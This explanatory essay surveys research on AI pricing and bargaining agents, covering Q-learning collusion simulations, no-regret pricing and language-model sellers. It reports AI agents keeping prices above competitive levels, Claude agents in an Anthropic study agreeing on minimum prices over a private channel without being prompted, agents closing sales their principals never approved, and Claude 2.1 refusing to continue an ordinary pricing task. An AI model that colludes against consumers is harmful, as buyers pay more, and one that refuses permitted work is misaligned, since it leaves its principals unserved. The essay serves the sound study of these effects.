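# Coordination and Empty Outcomes When AI Agents Bargain, Hire and Screen Each Other

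## What are these agents, and what would a good or bad outcome look like?

An AI agent, in the economic sense, is a program that chooses actions on behalf of a person or firm, called its *principal*. These agents set prices, make and answer offers, write job applications and sort the applications that come in. The terms "agent" and "principal" come from older economic work on human go-betweens such as brokers and estate agents, and many of the old worries about go-betweens also apply to AI agents. The newer situation is that both sides have AI agents.

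In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic set up a classified-ads market for 69 of its employees and let its language model, Claude, handle all the buying and selling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the sale of a ten-year-old folding bike. The seller's agent asked for around $75. The buyer's agent, speaking as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at the buyer's request, brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. Neither human approved the deal or knew about it beforehand.

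Whether $65 was a good result depends on the least the seller would have taken and the most the buyer would have paid, which are both facts outside the conversation. In bargaining, a good outcome is that the two sides trade when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, at a price both can accept. In hiring, it is that the job goes to someone who can do it, and in a market with several sellers, it is that competition pushes the price down towards cost.

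Agents can fall short of these standards because they misunderstand their principals. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, explain that people cannot fully spell out what they want, and that an agent may misread what they do spell out. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to contracts, which never cover every contingency either. But a market can also go wrong when every agent does its job well. Shahidi and colleagues note that adopting an agent may be rational for each consumer and each firm, even though the result is poor when everyone does it.

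### Trial and error, or reasoning in words

Much of the research on pricing agents uses *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. For a seller, an action is a price, and a situation might be the set of prices that everyone charged last round. All the program knows sits in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, give the rule that changes a cell after each round:

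new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α, the learning rate, sets how far a single result moves the estimate, and δ, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit of profit next round. Suppose a cell holds 1.00, the seller earns 0.20, and the best cell in the row it reaches next holds 1.20. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the cell moves to 1.028. In most rounds the program charges the price with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries one at random, since otherwise it would never revise low estimates for prices it had stopped charging. It learns slowly because it updates one cell at a time. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, behaviour typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

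Other learning algorithms aim for low *regret*, which is how much more an agent would have earned with the best alternative, given what the others did. If a seller charged 2.00 for a hundred rounds, and the best alternative was to charge 1.80 throughout and earn 10 more, its regret is 10. The comparison holds rivals' prices fixed, although they might have responded differently to another price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) notes that these learners do not work out how today's price will affect the opponent's later learning. Q-learning accounts for this effect only indirectly, through its estimates of what follows each situation.

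A language-model agent works from text instead of such a table. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), whose design later researchers have borrowed, the model receives a text each round. It contains an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the seller's cost, the last 100 rounds of everyone's prices with the seller's own sales and profits, and notes on plans and insights that the model wrote in the previous round. Those notes and the price history are the model's only memory between rounds. The model replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price.

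A language model needs no training period in the market because it already has whatever it learned about business, including price wars, from its original training text. Its goal is also a sentence in English, whereas a Q-learner's is a formula, so the wording of the goal can affect how it behaves. Agents built on language models also vary in design. Bichler and colleagues compare agents that name one price every round with agents that set probabilities over prices and keep them for 25 rounds. The two kinds can behave quite differently even when they use the same underlying model.

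### Coordination and emptiness

The usual standard for judging whether prices are too high comes from the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own. The *competitive benchmark* is the price at the Nash equilibrium of a single round of the market, and any price above it is *supracompetitive*.

Sellers engage in *explicit collusion* when they communicate and agree on prices above the competitive level. They can also sustain such prices without any agreement or message, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. This is *tacit coordination*, which also includes other jointly profitable conduct, such as staying out of each other's territory. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines it by the absence of an explicit agreement and the harm to consumers.

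Researchers disagree about how much evidence the word "collusion" requires. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition, under which it is enough that learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes without any human having designed them to. Calvano and colleagues ask for more. They want to see a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile for each seller to keep its price up, because a program may also charge high prices simply for want of having learned to undercut. The distinction has practical weight, since a firm would probably soon drop software that bad at its job, whereas it would have every reason to keep software that coordinates well. (Bichler and colleagues avoid the term altogether because of its legal connotations.)

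Tacit coordination is bad for customers, but the sellers' agents are serving their principals well. An *empty outcome* is a result that does not depend on the preferences or qualities it should reflect, and it may benefit nobody.

Hiring is the most familiar possible example of an empty outcome. Employers *screen* applicants, which means they use signals or tests to sort them by a quality they cannot see directly. A *signal* is an action that reveals a hidden quality and that takes money or effort or is hard to fake. In the economist Michael Spence's model, education is a signal because it is easier for able people to get. A carefully tailored application used to take some effort and skill. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, now sees "a sea of applicants" who "look pretty similar"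 because they all use AI tools to present themselves. This is an executive's impression, and LinkedIn sells an AI hiring assistant, so it does not establish how much information employers have lost.

At its extreme, though, the situation Shapero describes is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which good and bad types send the same signal, so it reveals nothing. The employer's software can still rank the applications and somebody still gets the job, but the ranking then depends on accidental differences in phrasing.

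A similar problem can arise in bargaining. Suppose every buyer's agent claims that its principal cannot go above $55, whatever the true limit. The seller's agent does best to ignore the claim, and once sellers' agents ignore it, buyers' agents have no reason to make it truthful. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, where messages carry no information and are ignored. Agents can also drift into an empty outcome that is not an equilibrium and stay there out of inertia, even though any of them could do better by changing its own behavior.

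### One market, worked through

A small model market shows how these ideas fit together. Calvano and colleagues used it with two sellers, and Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended it to four and put language models in charge of the prices. Each seller *i* offers one product at price pᵢ, and its share of all potential customers is

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / (Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ))

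Economists call this logit demand. The number a is the quality of each product, here 2 for all of them. The last term represents the option of buying nothing, which has value a₀ = 0. How much customers' tastes differ is measured by μ, here 0.25. If μ were close to zero, nearly everyone would buy from the cheapest seller. As μ increases, more customers stay with a favourite that costs a little more. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a seller's profit is (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ.

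A seller acting alone should raise its price until the extra money from the customers who stay just offsets the profit lost on those who leave. With this demand formula, that happens at a markup over cost of μ/(1 − q). When all four sellers price this way, each has a share of about 0.246, so the markup is 0.25/0.754 = 0.33 and the price is 1.33. Each seller earns about 0.08. A monopolist who owned all four products would use a markup of μ/(1 − 4q), because it keeps customers who switch between its products. Its price would be 2.05 and its profit 0.20 per product.

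The *collusion index* places any result on the scale between these two:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers capture, so 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. The table gives it for four cases in which all sellers charge the same price. Buyers' surplus is the value customers get beyond what they pay, averaged over all potential customers.

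| Price | Profit per seller | Customers who buy | Buyers' surplus | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.08 | 98% | 1.02 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.20 | 76% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 3.00 | 0.03 | 7% | 0.02 | −0.40 |

Coordination that raises the price from 1.33 to 2.05 serves the principals at others' expense. The four sellers together gain 0.48 and the buyers lose 0.66. The remaining 0.18 goes to no one, because some customers who would have paid more than the product costs to make now do without it.

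At 3.00 everybody is worse off. Some of Lee's markets froze at that price, which is why the table includes it. They froze there because the agents happened to post 3.00 in the first round. The price had nothing to do with costs or demand, which makes it an empty outcome in the strict sense. A single seller that cut its price to about 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned 0.54 in that round, about sixteen times what it earned at 3.00.

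The last row also shows a weakness of the index, which falls below zero both when sellers price too low and when they price too high. Four sellers who all charge 2.71 score 0, the same as four who all charge 1.33. Lee therefore reports prices alongside the index.

### Why a high price tempts sellers to cut it, and what can stop them

Suppose all four sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05. If three of them stay there, the fourth's best price is about 1.61, at which it would serve 59% of all potential customers instead of 19% and earn 0.355 instead of 0.201. Profit changes little near that price, and in Lee's example a cut to 1.50 earns the seller 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. A seller that keeps charging 2.05 therefore has a regret of 0.154 per round, the extra profit it could have earned by cutting. In a market that opens only once, nothing deters the sellers from cutting, and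 1.33 is the only price at which none of them could earn more by changing its own price.

Repetition changes the sum. Let the sellers meet every round, see each other's last prices, and follow a simple rule: charge 2.05 as long as everyone else has, and after any cut charge 1.33 for good. A cut still brings in an extra 0.154 today, but it costs 0.120 in every round that follows. With δ as the value today of a unit of profit next round, staying at the high price is worth at least as much as cutting when

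0.201/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.355 + δ × 0.081/(1 − δ)

which works out to

δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.081) ≈ 0.56

So the high price holds if each seller values profit in the next round at least 0.56 times as much as profit in the present one. The threat is believable because once all the others charge 1.33, no seller gains by charging anything else.

A firm would easily meet the 0.56 threshold, which corresponds to an interest rate of 78% per round. A seller whose agent changes prices daily discounts tomorrow's profit by a tiny fraction of a per cent. The result depends more on the other assumptions. If rivals need two rounds to respond to a price cut instead of one, the threshold rises to 0.75. With only two sellers in the same market, it is 0.39, since each has fewer customers to win from the other. The arrangement also requires that nobody know which round will be the last. In a known final round,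 every seller would cut its price because there would be no future profit to protect. Sellers would then have no reason to keep prices up in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the arrangement would fail from the start.

Permanent punishment is also harsher than necessary. One round at 1.33 would not deter a price cut, because the cutter gains 0.154 from the cut and loses only 0.12 in the punishment. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.74, and everyone can then return to 2.05. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues learned to do something similar, punishing for a limited time and then gradually returning to the old prices.

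The same reasoning supports many other prices, which makes it hard to predict the one sellers will charge. The threat of going back to 1.33 sustains a price of 1.60 as long as δ is at least 0.26, and 1.33 itself needs no threat. So for sellers with a δ of 0.6, 1.33, 1.60 and 2.05 are all equilibrium prices.

This is a small instance of the folk theorem, a family of results that game theorists passed around in the 1950s before anyone published them. If the players are patient enough, almost any feasible pattern of average profits can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the lowest profit the others could force on it. In Lee's market, that lowest profit is close to zero when three rivals are willing to sell below cost, so even 3.00, where everyone loses, could be an equilibrium among very patient sellers.

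Bichler and colleagues call repeated-game theory "an existence theory, not a selection theory", meaning that it identifies possible equilibria without predicting which one the agents will reach. The outcome depends on where the agents start, what they can observe and how they adjust, and researchers have mostly had to run the agents to find out what it is.

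## How do simple learning algorithms end up charging more than the competitive price?

Most of the argument about pricing algorithms goes back to one set of simulations by Calvano and colleagues. They let two Q-learning programs set prices in the two-seller version of the logit market described above, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs started with no information about costs, demand or each other, and each was programmed to maximize only its own long-run profit.

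Each program chose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. It remembered one round, so its situation, or *state*, was the pair of prices the two sellers had just charged. Its table had a row for each of the 15 × 15 = 225 states and a column for each price, which makes 3,375 estimates. In the main runs, the update rule given earlier had a learning rate α of 0.15 and a discount factor δ of 0.95.

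That rule includes the best estimate in the next row, so a price cut that tends to lead to a row with poor profits gets a lower estimate, even when the cut itself was profitable. This is the only way a Q-learning program can take retaliation into account.

At first the programs charged prices at random, then did so less often over time. The probability of a random price in round *t* was e^(−βt). With the β of 0.000004 used in the main runs, the probability was 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. This decline matters because a program cannot learn a good reply to a rival that is still choosing prices at random. Calvano and colleagues counted a run as finished when neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. With settings in the middle of the range they tried, this took 850,000 rounds on average.

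The trained programs charged well above the competitive price. The collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole range of learning and exploration settings, and averaged 0.85 in the main runs, which corresponds to a price of about 1.77. It was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. With two sellers, the programs settled on the same constant price in just over a quarter of the runs, and on two different prices or a short cycle in the rest.

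Two variations suggested that the programs' patience and memory mattered. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, of which up to 0.12 could be a rounding effect of the price grid. Programs that could not remember past prices also priced close to the competitive level. A threat of retaliation cannot work in either case, because the seller hardly values the future in the first and nobody can react to a price cut in the second.

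### The forced price cut

To see what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues made one of the trained programs cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. After that, both programs again set prices as they had learned to.

Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78 and one cuts its price to about 1.61. The cutter's profit rises from 0.32 to 0.36 for one round. In the next round the rival drops to about 1.54, and the two sellers then raise their prices again, usually reaching the old level after five to seven rounds. The profit the cutter lost during this period outweighed its gain in more than 95% of cases. After small cuts, both sellers went on to charge less than the cutter had. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign of punishment, since a system that was merely drifting back to its resting point would not move further away first.

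In this market both sellers set their prices at the same moment, which real sellers rarely do. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had Q-learning programs take turns instead. Each seller's price then stays fixed while the other responds, and each program needs to look only at its rival's current price. When the programs had few prices to choose from, they often reached equilibria with high prices backed by punishment. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they undercut each other step by step until one raised its price sharply and the undercutting began again. Petrol prices in some cities follow a similar pattern. The cycles were generally not equilibria, but the average price was still above the competitive level.

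Calvano and colleagues caution that turn-taking commits each seller to its price for a while, whereas software can change a price very quickly. The commitment may itself make coordination easier.

### Punishment, or a failure to learn?

Other researchers doubt that the programs are punishing anyone. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that operate batteries, and argue that apparent collusion can come from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. A program that tried undercutting only a few times, or only while its rival was pricing at random, has a poor estimate of how profitable undercutting is, and never corrects it once it stops experimenting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that this kind of lock-in can occur in standard Q-learning with any number of sellers, and gives a lower bound on its probability.

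Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a different cause, which they call spontaneous coupling. Their programs have no memory and keep one estimate per action. Suppose there are two prices. If both sellers charge the high one they earn 3 each, and if both charge the low one they earn 2 each. A seller that undercuts earns 4 and leaves the other with 1. The low price is always better by 1, whatever the rival does, yet the programs keep coming back to the high price:

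1. While both charge the high price, their estimates for it are close to 3. An occasional random trial of the low price earns 4, so the estimate for the low price rises until one program switches to it.
2. The other program now earns 1 at the high price and soon switches too.
3. Both earn 2, and their estimates for the low price fall. Their estimates for the high price hardly move, because they rarely charge it any more. Those estimates still reflect the time when both sellers were charging it.
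4. When the estimate for the low price drops below the outdated one, both programs return to the high price at nearly the same time and earn 3 again, which seems to confirm the estimate.

Simple learning programs can end up charging more than the competitive price because they update their estimates for prices they charge often much faster than their estimates for prices they rarely charge. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the coupling between the programs disappears if every estimate updates at the same speed.

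One way to achieve this is to let a program learn from prices it did not charge. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested this in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024). After each round, their programs calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updated all the estimates together. In the example, a program that had just charged the low price would also record that the high price would have earned 1, so the outdated estimate of 3 would not persist. With short-sighted programs, this change alone brought prices down to the competitive level. However, the seller needs to know enough about demand to calculate what the other prices would have earned.

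The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Sellers with no memory | Continued experimenting | Learning from prices not charged | Path of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Competitive price | High price survives | High price survives | Steady, with a short price war after a cut |
| Too little exploration | Price can stay high | Competitive price | Competitive price | Stuck at one level |
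| Coupled learning | Price can stay high | Competitive price | Competitive price | Swings between high and low |

The threat of a price war should still deter price cuts when algorithms also learn what they would have earned at prices they didn't charge. A patient seller that knows exactly what a cut would earn today still has to account for the price war that would follow. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's result does not test this, because the programs they studied ignore future profits.

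The evidence on exploration is mixed. Calvano and colleagues found that the collusion index tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot, which is hard to reconcile with Abada and Lambin's explanation. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners with enough random experimenting showed no collusion. The results may differ partly because exploration in Calvano and colleagues' runs always eventually faded, however much of it there had been.

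Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most thorough check so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same duopoly, stopped all learning, and examined the finished tables. Prices were again high, at about 1.775. This is 0.67 on their index, which is based on price rather than profit. The equivalent profit-based index is about 0.86, very close to the original result. The programs also responded to a forced price cut as before, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

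But the programs responded in the same way when the researchers made one of them *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price, on average to about 1.51, and then both returned to their earlier prices. In about nine pairs out of ten, the tables led back to the same prices from all 225 states, so prices had to return there after a price cut. The researchers also paired each program with a scripted seller that charged a high price until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it, and they faced the low price from then on.

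A seller that punishes price cuts may have reasons to react to any departure from the usual prices, including a rise, so the first of these results is not decisive. The profit calculation is stronger evidence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the most profitable plan against each rival, holding the rival's strategy fixed and allowing the seller to keep adjusting its price after the first cut instead of immediately returning to its old strategy. Such a plan raised profit by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported that their programs missed only about 0.2% of the profit they could have made. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the earlier calculation, which, as they read it, considers one price change at a time. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain was smaller but still substantial, at 10.4%.

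The price war deters a seller from cutting its price once and then returning to its old behaviour, but it would not deter a seller that planned ahead. Prices stay high because neither program ever tries the better plan. The famous result is therefore closer to a failure of exploration than to the cartels of economic theory. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because more experimentation might lead a seller to find the profitable cut and make it.

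Both mechanisms also appear in simulated financial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji had Q-learning traders with private information trade against each other. The traders learned to trade less aggressively and share higher profits without any agreement. In some markets they did this through punishment strategies, and in others because they had all learned the same biased estimates.

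### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that sellers can end up charging more than the competitive price even when they make no threats and optimise well, so punishment and failure to learn are not the only possible causes.

Their market is simpler than the one above. Two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1, and whoever charges less makes the sale. The competitive price is close to zero. The first seller uses a *no-regret* algorithm, meaning its average regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other seller does. The second seller draws its price at random from the same distribution every round, whatever the first seller does, so it cannot be threatening anyone.

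Suppose the second seller picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability.

1. The first seller faces a problem that never changes. If it charges *p*, it makes the sale whenever the other price is higher, which has probability 1 − *p*, so it earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average.
2. The best price is therefore 0.50, which earns 0.25. A no-regret algorithm must end up charging close to this in nearly every round, or its regret would keep growing.
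3. The second seller makes the sale whenever its own price is below 0.50. This happens half the time, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125.
4. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is almost nothing.

Ordinarily, sellers undercut each other until the price reaches cost. Here the second seller does not join in this repeated undercutting. It often charges a high price, so the first seller has no need to charge a low one, and the second makes its sales by pricing below the first. Any strategy that earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing will keep prices high, and the first seller also profits.

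The second seller can earn more by drawing its price from a different distribution, in which the chance of a price above *p* is *c*/*p* for every *p* between *c* and 1, and the price is exactly 1 with probability *c*. The first seller then earns *p* × *c*/*p* = *c* at any price in that range, so a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 its best choice. The second seller makes the sale whenever it charges less than that, and earns *c* × ln(1/*c*) on average. This is largest when *c* is 1/e, or about 0.37. Both sellers then earn about 0.37 and the buyer pays about 0.74, which agrees with what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

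Neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm. The first seller's algorithm already responds almost optimally to the second's fixed distribution of prices. For the second seller, the proof requires the first seller's algorithm to have a slightly stronger guarantee called *no swap regret*, which means that it also could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. Against such an algorithm, even a strategy that reacts to everything the first seller does earns the second seller no more than slightly above what a well-chosen fixed distribution would. The two algorithms are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, with prices near the monopoly level.

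The second seller does have high regret, because with its rival's price held just below 1, it could have earned almost 1 by charging slightly less. If it had done so, the first seller would have lowered its price too. Proposals to use regret as a test of competitive behaviour therefore need to cover both sellers.

The result also depends on the sellers using different kinds of algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if both use common no-regret algorithms, which mostly charge whatever price has the best record so far, prices converge to the competitive level. Charging the highest price in use is always worse than undercutting it, so both algorithms abandon that price, then the next highest, and so on.

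### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Plenty of pricing software uses a simpler method. According to Klein, operations researchers commonly estimate demand as if the seller were a monopolist, ignoring rivals' prices. This can raise prices by accident.

In a simple example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells 2.5 − (its own price) + 0.4 × (its rival's price). The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises their joint profit is 2.08. If a seller raises its price by 1 and its rival's price stays the same, it loses 1 unit of sales. But if its rival's price happened to rise by the same amount at the same time, it loses only 0.6 units, because customers have less reason to leave. A seller that looks only at its own past prices and sales would then underestimate how sensitive its customers are to price. If the two prices moved exactly together, its best price based on that mistaken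 estimate is 2.08, the monopoly price. If its rival's price moved half as much as its own, the result is 1.79.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show how sellers that experiment independently can end up charging more than the competitive price. Each firm tries random prices for a while, then charges the price that looks best based on its estimates, which it keeps updating. In that second phase, the firms' prices can start to move together, which biases the estimates and raises prices further above the competitive level. The effect persisted in simulations based on real market data, where firms had different products and costs.

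Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, doubt that sellers could rely on this. They add random noise to demand, so sellers must keep experimenting to learn anything. If the experiments die down, prices can settle anywhere from near the competitive level to near the monopoly level, depending on luck. In their simulations, most markets where both sellers experimented on the same schedule ended up above the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level, and that seller learned to respond well while the other kept making costly mistakes.

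Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller would therefore want to experiment more than the rest. If all of them keep varying their prices independently, the accidental link disappears and prices fall to the competitive level. Sellers that track their rivals' prices reach that level without the cost of endless experiments, so they earn more than those that do not. But the conclusion that every seller should track its rivals depends on this escalation. Two sellers that ignored each other and experimented less and less could earn more than two that tracked each other, at least until one of them deviated.

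### Could this happen outside a simulation?

The most obvious objection is that learning takes too long. At one price change every five minutes, 850,000 rounds take about eight years, and at one a day they take more than two thousand years. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) consider such timescales irrelevant to a firm's actual goals. Calvano and colleagues concede that speed is an open problem, but point out that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their software in a simulation first.

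Training the programs in advance is of limited help because they adapt so closely to their training partners. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. With learning still switched on, the index recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the exercise with learning switched off, coordination fell by 80% and did not recover. A firm using such a program would therefore have to let it learn again in the live market for tens of thousands of rounds. At five minutes a round, 20,000 rounds would take about ten weeks, which is expensive but not unreasonable.

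The simulations also assume that the sellers are very similar. In *Artificial Collusion*, both sellers use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. The researchers suspect that firms would need an explicit agreement to arrange all that. Calvano and colleagues tested some differences between the firms, and found that the index was still 0.76 when one seller's costs were half the other's. They list competition between different kinds of algorithm as an open question.

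A seller might also have good reason to abandon Q-learning. Den Boer and his co-authors report that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed it. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, and suggest that better algorithms may therefore reduce the problem. But exploiting a rival does not always mean undercutting it until prices fall. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market, a seller that optimises against a simple learner keeps prices high because that is more profitable.

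Real sellers can also choose among far more than 15 prices. With 200 prices and the same amount of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's price-based index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Calvano and colleagues ran their programs until behaviour was stable and found a smaller decline, with their profit-based index falling to 0.70 with 100 prices. Having more prices seems to weaken coordination mainly because the programs get less experience with each one.

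*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. Klein regards Q-learning as a proof of concept and expects real systems to use faster methods. Calvano and colleagues mention faster methods that adjust many neighbouring estimates after each round instead of one. Language models are used without this training.

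## Do language-model sellers raise prices without being told to?

Language models often charge more than the competitive price when their only instruction is to maximise profit. Fish and colleagues first reported this in 2024, using GPT-4 in the two-seller market where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, repeats the result with a newer model.

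The researchers first tested whether each model could set prices by giving it a market with no competitors. Of five models available in late 2023, only GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once because its advice might "take advantage of consumers". GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in 12 runs out of 12 when it could keep the notes on plans and insights that it wrote to itself each round, but in only 6 when the researchers erased them after every round.

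Two GPT-4 agents then competed for 300 rounds. Neither knew the demand formula or that its rival was a program. The researchers tested two versions of the agents' instructions, which both put long-run profit first and differed only in what followed. One told the agents to explore different prices but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The researchers ran each version 21 times.

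Prices ended up above the competitive level under both versions. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds when the instructions mentioned undercutting. They were higher when the instructions warned about profitability, in some runs above the monopoly price, and the sellers' profits came close to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more, agents with either set of instructions said yes 20 times out of 20. The mention of undercutting therefore gave them no new information, and the wording apparently changed only what they focused on.

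A firm could easily write the more harmful version by accident, because it reads like ordinary business caution. Asking the model beforehand whether it would help sellers collude would not be much use, since ChatGPT's answer to the researchers was no.

### Do the agents fear a price war?

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mention a price war, but 221 of those are about avoiding one. Agents given the warning about profitability wrote 60% of the 221.

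A model's written reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the agent's notes affected its prices. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and asked for a new price. The new prices were higher by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting, inserted the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the other notes cannot explain both changes, because the researchers erased them in both cases and prices moved in opposite directions. So a plan to avoid price wars does affect prices, although one sentence changes them only slightly.

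The agents' actual reactions to each other were mild. With the warning about profitability, sellers responded to a rival's 0.10 price cut by lowering their own price by about 0.01 on average in the next round, and by less in each round after that. The reaction was even weaker with the other instructions.

If both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single round, it gains about 0.028 immediately and loses only about 0.011 afterwards from a rival's reaction of this size. The agents may therefore have avoided price cuts because they expected a price war that their rivals would not have started. But the estimate of the rival's reaction comes from ordinary price movements, and a deliberate cut might have provoked a stronger response.

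Fish and colleagues also told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, although impatient sellers should find it harder to keep prices up. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The instruction was probably too weak to matter, since a seller can prefer early profit and still have a discount factor far above the 0.39 needed to sustain the monopoly price with two sellers.

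In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length and given the warning about profitability. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponded to a collusion index of 0.43. The newer model coordinated less well than GPT-4, which had come close to the monopoly profit with the same instructions, but customers still paid about a fifth more than the competitive price.

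Wording had a similar effect on buyers. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so two bidders who value an item equally should bid each other up to its full value. GPT-4 bidders did roughly that when told that higher bids win more often, keeping only 0.6% of the item's value as profit. They kept 11.5% when told that lower bids mean lower payments.

### Dividing the market and agreeing on prices

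Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing products between them. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), who put GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents in charge of two firms. Both firms could make the same two products, but each had lower costs for a different one. The agents chose how much to produce, and without exchanging messages, each withdrew from the product that the other made more cheaply.

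Some of this specialisation would happen under competition too, because a firm with higher costs produces less. It becomes tacit coordination when a firm gives up sales that would still have been profitable. Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) later ran the same kind of market with newer models and found that pairs of models from different companies coordinated about as much as pairs of the same model.

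When agents can talk to each other, they may make an agreement. In 2025 Agrawal and colleagues let language-model sellers chat during simulated double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that chatting made the sellers more likely to collude.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a faster case. Three to eight Claude agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, though nobody had suggested it. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

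Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. This is weaker evidence that the agents raised prices than their agreement on minimum prices, because sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to cost. Anthropic's short account does not give the price level in these runs.

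Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. This tendency could help sellers arrive at the same high price without communicating. It can also ruin cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does better if all cooperate, Anthropic's agents adopted the same strategy and then all betrayed each other at once.

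### Four models in one market

If running the same model helps sellers coordinate, markets with different models might have lower prices. Lee tested this in the four-seller market described earlier, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its company's cheapest model, and Lee set its reasoning to the lowest available level.

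Each agent saw everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds and could leave itself a plan and an insight, each up to 40 words long. Lee ran four markets in which every seller used the same model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with one seller from each model. Each of these 11 markets ran 20 times, for 200 rounds per run.

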